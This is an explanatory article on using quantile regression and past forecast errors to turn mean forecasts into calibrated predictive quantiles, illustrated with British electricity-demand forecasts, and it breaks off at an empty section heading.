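# Quantile regression on forecast errors: turning a mean forecast into calibrated predictive quantiles

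## Point forecasts, forecast errors and calibrated quantiles

Quantile regression on forecast errors is a statistical technique for adding probabilities to a single-number forecast. Many forecasting systems, from simple regression equations to neural networks, give only the expected value of the quantity they forecast. The technique uses their past errors, which show how far and in which direction the forecasts tend to miss, to produce statements such as "with 90% probability the outcome will be no higher than this". The econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in a 1978 paper.

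### A forecast of tomorrow's demand

Each morning Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), publishes a forecast of national electricity demand for every half hour of the following day. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) compares a month of these forecasts with actual demand. The average absolute error was 813 megawatts (MW), against 525 MW for the same month over the previous five years. Demand ranged from 12.9 to 31.0 gigawatts (GW), and the largest error for any half hour was 4.1 GW.

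Let Y be the demand at six tomorrow evening, which is still unknown, and let x be everything the forecaster knows: the weather forecast, the day of the week and recent demand. A mean forecast f(x) is the expected value of Y given x, roughly the average demand over many evenings with the same x. The forecast error is e = Y − f(x), so a positive error means that demand was higher than forecast.

Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, explain that an "error" is the part of the outcome that the forecaster could not predict, not a mistake. They also distinguish forecast errors, which come from new data, from residuals, which come from the data used to fit the model. In a linear regression with a constant term, the residuals add up to exactly zero, according to OTexts' *Evaluating the regression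 model*, from a later edition of the same book. A model can therefore appear unbiased on old data and still forecast 500 MW too low all next winter. Learning how a forecast misses requires errors from cases that were not used to fit it, and a collection of such past forecasts and outcomes is a calibration set.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for a "best" forecast has no definite meaning until the forecaster knows how errors will be penalized. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, and under absolute error it is the median, which has half the probability on each side. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who knew the true mean each day with one who always answered 0.05. The first did better on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the second did slightly better on absolute error, 0.96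 to 0.97, because the asset's value is usually small and occasionally huge, which pulls the mean far above the median.

NESO reports absolute errors, so a team trying only to minimise that figure would do best to publish medians. This matters less for learning from errors. If a forecast is always 200 MW below the true mean, its past errors will include that gap, and so will a correction built from them.

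### Quantiles and intervals

The distribution function F(y) gives the probability that Y is at or below y, and it rises from 0 to 1 as y grows. For τ between 0 and 1, the quantile at level τ is the value that Y falls at or below with probability τ. If F rises without jumps or flat stretches, exactly one value q satisfies F(q) = τ. Otherwise, the quantile is usually defined as the smallest y for which F(y) is at least τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

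F(y | x) is the distribution function of demand given x, the information available to the forecaster. Its τ-quantile can change with x, since demand has a different distribution on a mild Sunday than on a freezing Tuesday. A predictive quantile is a forecast of that τ-quantile, issued before the outcome.

The mean forecast and the error quantiles fit together in a simple way. Once x is in hand, f(x) is a fixed number, so "Y is at most f(x) + c" and "e is at most c" are the same event and have the same probability. Hence:

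τ-quantile of Y given x = f(x) + τ-quantile of e given x.

Given x, all remaining uncertainty about tomorrow's demand is in the forecast error. Suppose, using invented figures, that the forecast for six o'clock is 24,000 MW, and that on evenings like this one the error has a 0.1-quantile of −900 MW and a 0.9-quantile of +1,300 MW. Adding these to the forecast gives predictive quantiles of 23,100 and 25,300 MW. The predictive quantiles need not be equally far from the forecast, as in this example.

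Two predictive quantiles make a prediction interval. Demand falls at or below 23,100 MW with probability 0.1 and at or below 25,300 MW with probability 0.9, so it falls between the two with probability 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The same subtraction works for any pair of levels, so the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles bound a 90% interval.

### Why the mean does not settle a decision

Suppose the operator must commit generation a day ahead, and each megawatt of shortfall costs £90 in emergency purchases while each unused megawatt wastes £10. If the operator has committed an amount a, one more megawatt will be needed with probability 1 − F(a), saving £90, and unused with probability F(a), wasting £10. Adding it is worthwhile as long as 90 × (1 − F(a)) exceeds 10 × F(a), that is, as long as F(a) is below 0.9. The operator should therefore commit up to the 0.9-quantile, which is 25,300 MW in the example. For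 other costs, the quantile level is the cost of falling short divided by the sum of the two costs. Equal costs give the median, so even then the mean is the right amount only when it equals the median, as it does for a symmetric distribution.

On a second evening, the mean forecast is again 24,000 MW, but the skies are changeable and the 0.9-quantile of the error is +2,600 MW, so the right commitment is 26,600 MW. The right commitments for the two evenings differ by 1,300 MW, so no rule based on the mean alone can give both. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, states the general result that, for a class of economically relevant costs, the best single number is a quantile whose level reflects the different costs of forecasting too low and too high. The asymmetric cost in this example is, up to scale, the pinball loss, which quantile regression minimizes to estimate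 quantiles.

Operators have long known that a mean forecast alone is not enough. *Application-Driven Learning* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) describes the common practice of forecasting load by least squares, which estimates the mean, and then setting reserves by simple rules based on the quantiles, extremes or standard deviation of past errors. It also cites the California operator's market report for 2019, according to which control-room staff routinely raised the short-term load forecasts. Raising forecasts this way in effect targets a high quantile without specifying its level.

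Shortfalls do happen. On 23 June 2026, by the account of the energy consultant's blog Watt-Logic, British demand ran more than 1,500 MW above the day-ahead forecast in the late afternoon, while the rules require a reserve of 1,400 MW against the loss of the largest single source. (NESO also revises its forecasts during the day but does not publish the revisions, so the control room may have seen part of the gap coming.)

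A single quantile is of limited use to a network operator because the argument above assumes a fixed cost per megawatt in each direction. A real network has thousands of connection points, and its costs depend on which plant is running where. Dias Garcia and colleagues instead train the forecast directly on the cost of the resulting dispatch, which in their tests beat the usual sequence of forecasting first and scheduling afterwards. Their forecast is made for one decision, though, while quantiles can be used by anyone who knows their own cost in each direction.

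### Calibration and sharpness

A predictive quantile is a claim about how often outcomes will fall at or below it, so it can be checked against observed outcomes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a predicted quantile, or inside a predicted interval. If an operator issues a 0.9-quantile of demand for each of 1,000 half hours and demand stays at or below it in 870, the coverage is 87%.

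A forecaster has overall calibration when coverage equals the stated level on average over all cases. In *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) write this condition as P(Y ≤ G) = τ for every level τ, where G is the predicted τ-quantile, which varies from case to case. They also point out that, because the condition averages over all predictions, it does not guarantee calibration for any particular kind of prediction.

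Conditional calibration closes that gap by requiring P(Y ≤ G | x) = τ, so that coverage is right in each kind of situation. In demand forecasting, for example, NESO reports that its new solar models perform well under overcast or clear skies but need further work for changing conditions. A 0.9-quantile that covers 96% of settled afternoons and 78% of changeable ones could still average 90%, but the operator would too often be short of reserve on the changeable afternoons, when it matters most.

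The extreme case is a forecaster who ignores today altogether and always issues the historical distribution of outcomes. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, put such a forecaster through a simulation. Each day they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to play the part of the current state of the weather. The outcome was then a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution. The historical forecaster never looks at μ. Over many days the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 (the two variances add), so the historical forecaster issues that one, every day. After 10,000 days the record looked like this:

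| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 50% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Historical | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |

Coverage does not distinguish the two forecasters. The historical forecaster's 90% interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time when μ is 2. Its coverage averages 90% over all days but differs from 90% on most of them, and because the interval never changes, a user learns nothing from it about the day ahead.

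The British figures are a cruder example of the same point. An interval from 12.9 to 31.0 GW would have covered every half hour of July 2026, but it is 18 GW wide, and NESO's forecasts were typically within about 1 GW of the actual value.

The table's last two columns measure sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast such as the historical forecaster. Because an interval of width zero is perfectly sharp even when it is wrong, they recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

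That recommendation can favor the wrong forecaster if calibration is checked only overall. Suppose half of all evenings are calm, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are volatile, with standard deviation 3. Correct 90% intervals have widths 3.29 and 9.87, which average 6.58. A forecaster could instead issue 97% intervals on calm evenings and 83% intervals on volatile ones, and label them all 90%. Overall coverage is still exactly 90%, but the widths are now 4.34 and 8.23, which average 6.29. This second forecaster would be chosen under the rule "sharpest subject to overall calibration", despite covering too little on volatile evenings. In the 2007 paper, Gneiting and colleagues construct full predictive distributions with the same defect: they are calibrated overall but have a smaller average variance than the true distributions.

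So calibration should be conditional, but there is a choice of what to condition on. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, condition on the forecast itself. They ask whether, among all cases in which the forecaster issued a given distribution, the outcomes followed it. The historical forecaster is calibrated in this sense, because it issues only one distribution and the outcomes do follow it. Gneiting and Resin accept this, holding that an evaluator should judge forecasts from the forecasts and outcomes alone. They leave aside the stricter notion that conditions on the situation x, which other authors call "strong" or "individual" calibration.

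The stricter notion of calibration is the relevant one for a user deciding about tomorrow, but it always depends on which variables x includes. If x includes only temperature and weekday, the quantiles can be right for every combination of the two and still be wrong on days with a World Cup match.

### The task

The calibration set contains n past cases, each with a forecast f(xᵢ), an outcome yᵢ and any recorded parts of xᵢ. Given a new forecast f(x) whose outcome is unknown, the task is to produce, for each chosen level τ, a number that the outcome will be at or below with probability τ. Coverage should match τ over all cases and, as nearly as the data allow, in each recognisable kind of situation. Among quantiles that meet these criteria, sharper ones are better.

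The forecasting system can stay a black box, because only its output and past errors are needed. For example, one method in the 2007 paper forecast wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. Its point forecast was the latest measured speed, and its predictive distribution consisted of that speed plus each of the 19 most recent errors, with any negative speed set to zero. Over 5,136 forecasts, its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes.

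Forecasters have to assume that new errors will resemble old ones, and the rise from 525 to 813 MW in NESO's July figures suggests that this assumption can fail. They also have to choose a shape for the error distribution. The most common choice is to put the same normal curve around every forecast.

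## A Gaussian with one fixed variance, and when it fails

A fixed-variance Gaussian needs only one number besides the forecast. The forecaster computes the standard deviation σ of past errors and then, for every new case and every level τ, issues

predictive τ-quantile = f(x) + z_τ · σ.

Here z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for the median, ±1.28 for the 0.9- and 0.1-quantiles, and ±2.33 for the 0.99- and 0.01-quantiles. If the demand forecast is 24,000 MW and σ is 1,000 MW, the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles are about 22,720 and 25,280 MW. Because σ is fixed, the interval between them is equally wide for every forecast.

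### Why it is the default

Widely used forecasting packages produce Gaussian intervals with one fixed variance, and the benchmark study *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the standard baseline. They are common because they are convenient and because fitting a forecast by least squares in effect fits this distribution too.

Suppose the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The log-likelihood of n past outcomes (the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to them) is

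−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

The forecast f enters the likelihood only through the sum of squares, so for any σ the f with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², the mean squared error. A team that has trained a neural network by least squares can get σ by taking the square root of the mean squared error in its training log.

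Least squares estimates the mean for errors of almost any shape, so an accurate mean forecast is not evidence that the errors are normal. A Gaussian with one fixed variance gives the right probability at every level only if the errors average zero, follow a normal curve, have the same spread in every case, and keep the distribution they had when the forecaster measured σ. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and each failure distorts the quantiles in a different way.

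### Bias

Suppose outcomes average one σ above the forecast. The 80% interval still runs from 1.28σ below the forecast to 1.28σ above it, so its coverage is Φ(0.28) − Φ(−2.28) = 0.611 − 0.011, or 60%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Nearly all the misses are above the interval.

This assumes that σ measures the scatter of the errors around their own mean. If the forecaster uses the root mean squared error instead, as in the likelihood argument, the bias inflates σ by a factor of √2. Coverage of the 80% interval then recovers to 79%, but 21% of outcomes land above it and only 0.2% below. The intended 0.9-quantile is actually a 0.79-quantile, so an operator who commits generation up to it will run short about twice as often as planned. This is easy to fix by adding the average past error μ to the forecast and using f(x) + μ + z_τ·σ.

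### Shape

Errors distributed as a unit exponential variable minus 1, for example, have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the recipe requires. But most are small and negative, and a few are large and positive.

| Level τ | Gaussian quantile | True quantile | Share of errors at or below the Gaussian quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.28 | −0.89 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.31 | 63.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 89.8% |
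| 0.99 | 2.33 | 3.61 | 96.4% |

No error can fall below −1, so the 80% interval misses only on the upper side and covers 90% of errors. The 0.9-quantile happens to be almost exactly right, but the 0.99-quantile is so low that errors exceed it 3.6% of the time instead of 1%. A user with moderate costs of falling short would notice nothing wrong, while a user who needs a 1-in-100 safeguard would have one that fails about once in 28 cases.

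A Gaussian can also fail when errors are symmetric. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and very large and very small errors are both more common than under a normal with the same variance. A Gaussian with the correct variance therefore has a 50% interval that is too wide, covering 67% of outcomes, and a 99.9% interval that is too narrow, missing 1.1% of outcomes, eleven times as many as it should. Its 95% interval is nearly right, covering 96%.

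British demand errors show signs of this. NESO's average absolute error in July was 813 MW, which implies a σ of about 1,020 MW if the errors are normal, because the average absolute error is then 0.80σ. The month's largest error, 4.1 GW, is four times that σ. Normal errors would be that large in only about one half hour out of 17,000, and July has 1,488 half hours.

Electricity prices are a more extreme case. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, studied hourly day-ahead prices in Britain. Between 2023 and 2025 the yearly median stayed within a band of about £18 per megawatt-hour, while the yearly maximum rose from £260 to £620. In 2025 the price was above £200 in 52 hours, or 0.6% of the year, and below zero in 149. Even a benchmark that built its 90% interval from estimated quantiles, without a normal curve, covered only 6% of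 the hours above £200, though it covered 89.3% of all hours. Some of that gap is expected, because even an ideal forecaster does worse on cases selected afterwards for being extreme. But a combination of a forest of decision trees and a neural network covered 65% of the same hours, so most of the failure was avoidable. A Gaussian of constant width cannot avoid it, because its interval is as wide on a quiet Sunday night as in a winter evening peak.

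### Unequal spread

The previous section's evenings, half calm (standard deviation 1) and half volatile (standard deviation 3), show what happens when the Gaussian shape is right but the spread varies. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so σ = 2.24 and the 90% interval is ±3.68 around every forecast. This interval covers 89% of all evenings, but 99.98% of the calm ones and only 78% of the volatile ones.

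The operator wants the 0.9-quantile, which the pooled variance puts at 2.87 above the forecast. The correct value is 1.28 above the forecast on calm evenings and 3.84 above it on volatile ones. The operator therefore overpays for reserve on the calm evenings, which are half of the total, and runs short on 17% of the volatile ones.

A forecaster who looks only at the pooled errors may mistake changing variance for a heavy-tailed error distribution, because mixing two normal distributions of different widths produces heavy tails. Errors exceed the Gaussian 0.99-quantile 2.1% of the time, and all of these errors occur on volatile evenings. Replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one of constant width would widen the 90% interval slightly, to ±3.84, and make overall coverage exactly 90%. But coverage on volatile evenings would rise only from 78% to 80%, because the interval would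 still have the same width every evening.

### When new errors are larger than old ones

Forecasters usually estimate σ from the data used to fit the model. Errors on new data are usually larger, so the intervals tend to cover too few outcomes. Chris Chatfield reviewed the evidence in *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993) and *Prediction Intervals* (1998). In one experiment he recounts, neural networks were fitted to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, and the standard deviation of their errors was about twice as large on new data as on the fitting data. When σ is half its proper value, a nominal 95% interval covers 67% of outcomes. Rob Hyndman found a similar shortfall in a 2002 study, summarised in Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). In that study, 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weight recent observations more heavily,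 covered between 71% and 87% of new outcomes.

Chatfield gives several causes besides non-normal errors. The forecaster estimates the model's parameters from limited data, may have to forecast the explanatory variables too, and may have picked the wrong model, and the process being forecast may change. Parameter estimation matters least, because its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is usually small beyond about 50 observations. Picking the wrong model can matter a lot. Chatfield cites a 1995 study by Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future, given one chosen model, made up only about 20% of the total variance. By that estimate, a σ computed from that one model would be about 0.45 (√0.2) times the size it should be.

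Changes in the world can push σ in either direction. NESO's average error was larger in July 2026 than in the same month of earlier years. Had the errors been normal in both periods, a 90% interval built on the earlier σ would have covered only 71% of half hours in July 2026. The opposite happened in the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares classical time-series methods with Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3. When a simulated series jumped to a new level partway through, the errors around the jump inflated the estimated variance, and the classical methods' 80% intervals went on to cover between 97% and 100% of outcomes. Those intervals were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's, which covered 83% to 89%. (A later section takes up methods that keep σ or the quantiles up to date.)

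### Lee and Scholtes's simulations

In the arithmetic above, only one assumption fails at a time and σ is known. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, tested what happens when the forecaster must estimate everything from a short series. They generated series of 120 observations from three simple time-series models, built 80% intervals for one to ten steps ahead, and checked each interval against 1,000 simulated continuations of the series. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. In one of the models, a first-order autoregression or AR(1), each value is 0.85 times the previous value plus a random shock.

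Their model-based interval is the software default, a normal curve centred on the forecast with σ taken from the fitted model's own formula. They compared it with two intervals built from out-of-sample errors. They collected 90 one-step errors by moving a window of 30 observations along the series and forecasting the value after each window. One interval is Gaussian, f(x) + μ + z_τ·σ, with μ and σ estimated from these errors. The other uses raw error quantiles, adding the 10th and 82nd of the 90 sorted errors to the forecast.

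| Setting (nominal coverage 80%) | Model-based Gaussian | Gaussian from out-of-sample errors | Raw error quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AR(1), normal errors, 1 step ahead | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct AR(1), exponential errors, 1 step | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| AR(1) forecast with a bias of one σ, 1 step | 59.5% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| AR(1) fitted to a random walk, 10 steps | 67.5% | 72.8% | 71.2% |
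| Random walk fitted to an AR(1) series, 10 steps | 91.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% |

The model-based coverage figures for exponential errors and for bias are within one percentage point of the 90% and 60% worked out earlier, so estimating from 120 observations adds little to the miscoverage in those two cases. The shape of the error distribution matters less at longer horizons. With exponential errors, model-based coverage drops from 89.1% one step ahead to 76.1% ten steps ahead, because a ten-step error is a sum of ten shocks, which is closer to normal.

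In the last two rows of the table, the error distribution is correct, but the forecaster uses the wrong formula for how the variance grows with the horizon. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a shock, so the variance of the ten-step error is ten times that of the one-step error. Under an AR(1) formula the variance levels off, and with a coefficient of 0.95 it is only 6.6 times as large at ten steps, so the interval is too narrow. When the series is AR(1) and the forecaster assumes a random walk, the one-step variance is multiplied by ten, although the true factor for this series is 5.4, and the interval is too wide. These mistakes are easy to make. In Lee and Scholtes's simulations, a standard statistical test failed to tell the AR(1) series from a random walk about 70% of the time, and a common criterion for choosing the order of an autoregression picked the right one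 in 72% of cases for one model and 53% for another. When the model was wrong, longer series did not improve the model-based coverage.

Out-of-sample errors protect against bias and wrong formulas because they contain the effects of both. They help much less when the errors aren't normally distributed and the forecaster still fits a normal curve to them, as the 86.7% for exponential errors shows. All three methods in the table use the same μ and σ, or the same raw quantiles, in every case, so none of them responds to calm and volatile periods when the forecasting model does not. Lee and Scholtes name this as the main limitation of their approach.

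They also applied the three methods to real exchange rates, the inflation-adjusted price of a US dollar in each of nine currencies. For Canada, the model-based 50% interval covered 49% of monthly outcomes, but the 95% interval covered only 89%. The normal assumption is probably not the main cause of this shortfall. At the 95% level, the Gaussian from out-of-sample errors covered 90% and the raw quantiles covered 91%, so dropping the assumption recovered at most two of the six missing percentage points.

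### When the Gaussian is the better choice

With the correct model and normal errors, the Gaussian from out-of-sample errors came closer to 80% than the raw quantiles did, at 79.2% against 77.9%. The reason is statistical efficiency. A mean and a standard deviation use every error, whereas a raw 0.9-quantile depends on the few errors that happen to lie near it. With n independent normal errors, the standard error of the estimated τ-quantile is roughly

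- σ √((1 + z_τ²/2) / n) for the Gaussian recipe with estimated mean and standard deviation, and
- σ √(τ(1 − τ) / (n φ(z_τ)²)) for the raw quantile, where φ is the standard normal density.

With 90 forecast errors, the standard error of the estimated 0.9 quantile is 0.14σ for the Gaussian and 0.18σ for the raw quantile. At the 0.99 level, the standard errors are 0.20σ and 0.39σ. To match the Gaussian's precision, the raw quantile needs 1.6 times as many forecast errors at 0.9 and 3.8 times as many at 0.99.

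The normal curve is a reasonable choice when data are scarce and the errors look close to normal, but the gain is modest. In Lee and Scholtes's table, the Gaussian beats the raw quantiles by 1.3 points when its shape is right. When the errors are exponential, it misses the target by 6.7 points, against 1.9 for the raw quantiles. At extreme levels the trade-off is worse than the formulas suggest, because the Gaussian is most precise where a small departure from normality does the most harm.

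Chatfield listed the reasons to distrust the formula but still preferred it for its simplicity, with conditions. Chatfield advised forecasters to check that the errors are roughly normal, state their assumptions, and issue 80% or 90% intervals rather than 95% ones, to avoid relying on the tails. Chatfield added that the worst failures come from sudden changes in the underlying process, and that any other method would fail then too. This is fair for a break that nobody could foresee. But it doesn't justify using the formula when the spread varies in ways the forecaster could have known about, as on the volatile evenings, when even an 80% interval goes wrong.

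How much a fixed-variance Gaussian loses depends on the quantity being forecast. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes such Gaussians as typically very adequate for temperature. Its experiments on nearly three million forecasts of upper-air temperature support this indirectly. EasyUQ, which lets the spread and shape of the distribution vary with the forecast, scored almost the same as a method that puts essentially the same distribution around every forecast. For forecasts three days ahead, their scores were 0.736 and 0.731 degrees, where lower is better. For daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, EasyUQ was clearly better one day ahead, scoring 0.73 millimetres against 0.89. Rain is often exactly zero and occasionally very heavy, and a distribution of constant shape around a forecast of 0.4 mm puts much of its probability on negative rainfall.

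Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested methods for learning the distribution from past errors on 14,407 monthly series from a forecasting competition. Every method beat the default Gaussian on average, by at most 4.6%. That figure averages over many kinds of series and over the whole distribution, so gains in the tails of a few of them could still be large.

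### Repairs that keep a named distribution

A forecaster can fix most of these faults and still use a formula. The simplest fix for unequal spread is a separate σ for each group of similar cases. The baseline in *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) is a normal curve around a bias-corrected temperature forecast, with a separate σ for every station, starting time, lead time and month. Grouping works as long as each group contains enough past errors to estimate σ.

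When there are too many groups, or when spread changes smoothly, the forecaster can make the variance a function of predictors. In 2005 Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced the version that became standard in meteorology, now usually called nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression. Weather centres run several forecasts from slightly different starting conditions or models, and the runs tend to disagree more when the weather is harder to predict. The method takes a weighted average of the runs as the mean and sets

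variance = c + d·S²,

where S² is the variance among the runs and the constants c and d are at least zero. With d = 0 it reduces to the fixed-variance Gaussian, which Gneiting and colleagues call "static".

To estimate c and d by maximum likelihood, the forecaster minimises Σ [log vᵢ + eᵢ²/vᵢ], where vᵢ = c + d·Sᵢ² is the variance assigned to case i and eᵢ is its error. The term eᵢ²/vᵢ penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and log vᵢ penalises an unnecessarily large one. On average the sum is smallest when each vᵢ equals the true error variance of its case. If S² were 1 on calm evenings and 9 on volatile ones, the fit would approach c = 0 and d = 1, and the 90% intervals would approach the correct ±1.64 and ±4.93.

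Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on two-day forecasts of air pressure and temperature in the Pacific Northwest, refitting it each day on the latest 40 days of data. The range of the five raw runs should have contained two thirds of the outcomes, but it contained 54% for pressure and 29% for temperature. The fitted intervals at the same nominal level covered 66% and 69% when the fit minimised the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole predictive distribution is from the outcome. Maximum likelihood gave wider intervals, which covered 68% and 73%, because it penalises large misses so heavily that a few outliers inflate the variance.

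However, the estimates of d for pressure were mostly close to zero. On 25 May 2000, for example, the fit gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00, a constant σ of 2.4 millibars. In the 40 days used for that fit, the correlation between S² and the squared error was just 0.11, and a variance formula helps only to the extent that its predictors are related to the size of the error. Most of the improvement for pressure therefore came from removing bias and setting a constant variance to the right size.

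Forecasters with a single mean forecast have no S², but they can use other signals, such as time of day, season and the forecast itself. *AutoPQ* (Meisenbacher, Taubert and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assumes normal errors and trains a neural network to predict their standard deviation. In finance the usual signal is the size of recent errors. The GARCH model, one of the methods that Zaborowski and colleagues tested, sets today's variance to ω + α·(yesterday's error)² + β·(yesterday's variance), where ω, α and β are constants. With ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the long-run variance is 1. If the variance is at that level and an error of three standard deviations occurs, the next day's variance is 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.8. The interval is then 34% wider, and it narrows gradually if no more large errors follow.

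Skewed errors often come from quantities that vary in percentage terms, such as sales that grow over the years. Chatfield recommends working with logarithms in that case. The forecaster finds an interval for log Y and exponentiates its endpoints. Because the exponential function is increasing, the new interval contains Y with the same probability that the original contains log Y. If log Y is normal with standard deviation 0.3 and the median of Y is 100, the 90% interval runs from 61 to 164, extending further above the median than below it.

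The converted centre is the median of a skewed distribution, and the mean is higher by a factor of exp(0.3²/2) = 1.046. If the forecast of 100 is a mean, the median is 95.6 and the interval runs from 58 to 157. Logarithms also require positive values, so they can't be used for British electricity prices in those 149 hours.

Errors with heavy tails need a different distribution from the normal, with its own multiplier in place of z_τ. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, the multiplier is 2.62 instead of 2.33 at the 0.99 level and 5.90 instead of 3.09 at the 0.999 level. The forecaster must also estimate the degrees of freedom, and the evidence for them comes from the few largest errors. The gain can be small when the variance already depends on good predictors. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) uses such models for rainfall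 in Innsbruck, and Student's t and the logistic, which is also heavy-tailed, beat the normal only slightly.

All these repairs require the forecaster to choose a family of distributions in advance. In their review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) report that such parametric methods are easy to fit and widely used. They also report that choosing the family remains a limitation, and often requires elaborate tuning or mixtures of several distributions for a single variable. Rainfall and temperature need different families, and each new variable requires another choice. Quantile regression on the errors fits each chosen quantile directly, without assuming a family.

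## Why minimising the pinball loss gives the quantile

The pinball loss does for a quantile what squared error does for the mean: its expected value is smallest there. If a forecaster predicts q for the τ-quantile and the outcome is y, the difference is u = y − q and the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = max(τu, (τ − 1)u).

When the outcome is above the prediction, u is positive and the loss is τ per unit of the gap. When the outcome is below, the loss is 1 − τ per unit. At τ = 0.9, an outcome 100 MW above the prediction gives a loss of 90, and one 100 MW below gives a loss of 10. The graph of the loss against u is a V with its point at zero. At τ = 0.5 the two arms are equally steep, and the loss is half the absolute error. The right arm is steeper at higher τ and the left arm at lower τ. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), which estimates tree heights by remote sensing, uses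 the example of τ = 0.2, where a metre of overestimate gives a loss of 0.8 and a metre of underestimate gives 0.2.

The network operator's costs in the first section, £90 and £10 per megawatt, are the pinball loss at level 0.9 multiplied by 100. The general proof extends the operator's comparison to any level and any distribution.

### The derivative of the expected loss

Let L(q) be the expected loss from predicting q, and suppose for now that Y has a density. Then

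L(q) = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^q (q − y) dF(y).

Raise q by a small amount. Outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), are now closer to the prediction, and each saves τ per unit. Outcomes below q, which have probability F(q), are now further away, and each costs 1 − τ more per unit. The boundary between the two integrals also moves, but the loss is zero there, so the move adds nothing. Hence

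L′(q) = (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

*The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives the same calculation in two lines. The expected loss L falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above it, so its minimum is where F(q) = τ, which defines the τ-quantile. The slope of L never decreases because F never decreases, so L is convex and a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

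The derivative of the expected pinball loss depends on the probability that the outcome falls below q, but not on how far below it falls. The derivative of the expected squared error, 2(q − E[Y]), does depend on how far outcomes lie from q, so minimising squared error gives the mean.

The result is older than quantile regression. Gneiting finds it in decision-theory textbooks of the 1960s, and Koenker's *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017) traces asymmetric linear losses back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

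### The cost of predicting the wrong value

The same idea gives the exact cost of missing the quantile, without assuming a density. Fix an outcome y and let the prediction t vary. The loss falls at rate τ while t is below y and rises at rate 1 − τ once t has passed it. Its slope is therefore 1{y ≤ t} − τ, where 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Adding up this slope from the true quantile q* to some other prediction q, and averaging over Y, gives

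L(q) − L(q*) = ∫_{q*}^{q} (F(t) − τ) dt.

This excess loss is the area between the curve F and a horizontal line at height τ, measured from q* to q. It cannot be negative. To the right of q*, the curve is on or above the line. To the left, the curve is below the line, but the integral from q* to q runs backwards, which makes the result positive.

Suppose errors are spread evenly between −1,000 and +1,000 MW, so the 0.9-quantile is 800 MW. An estimate of 600 MW would cover 80% of errors. Its excess expected loss is the area between the cumulative distribution and the 0.9 level from 600 to 800 MW. This area is a triangle 200 MW wide and 0.1 high, so the excess is 10 MW. The expected pinball loss, calculated directly, is 90 MW at 800 MW and 100 MW at 600 MW, which gives the same difference.

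The expected loss is finite only if Y has a finite mean. The excess loss is always finite, because it is at most |q − q*|, so the argument holds even when Y's tails are too heavy for it to have a finite mean.

### Jumps and flat stretches

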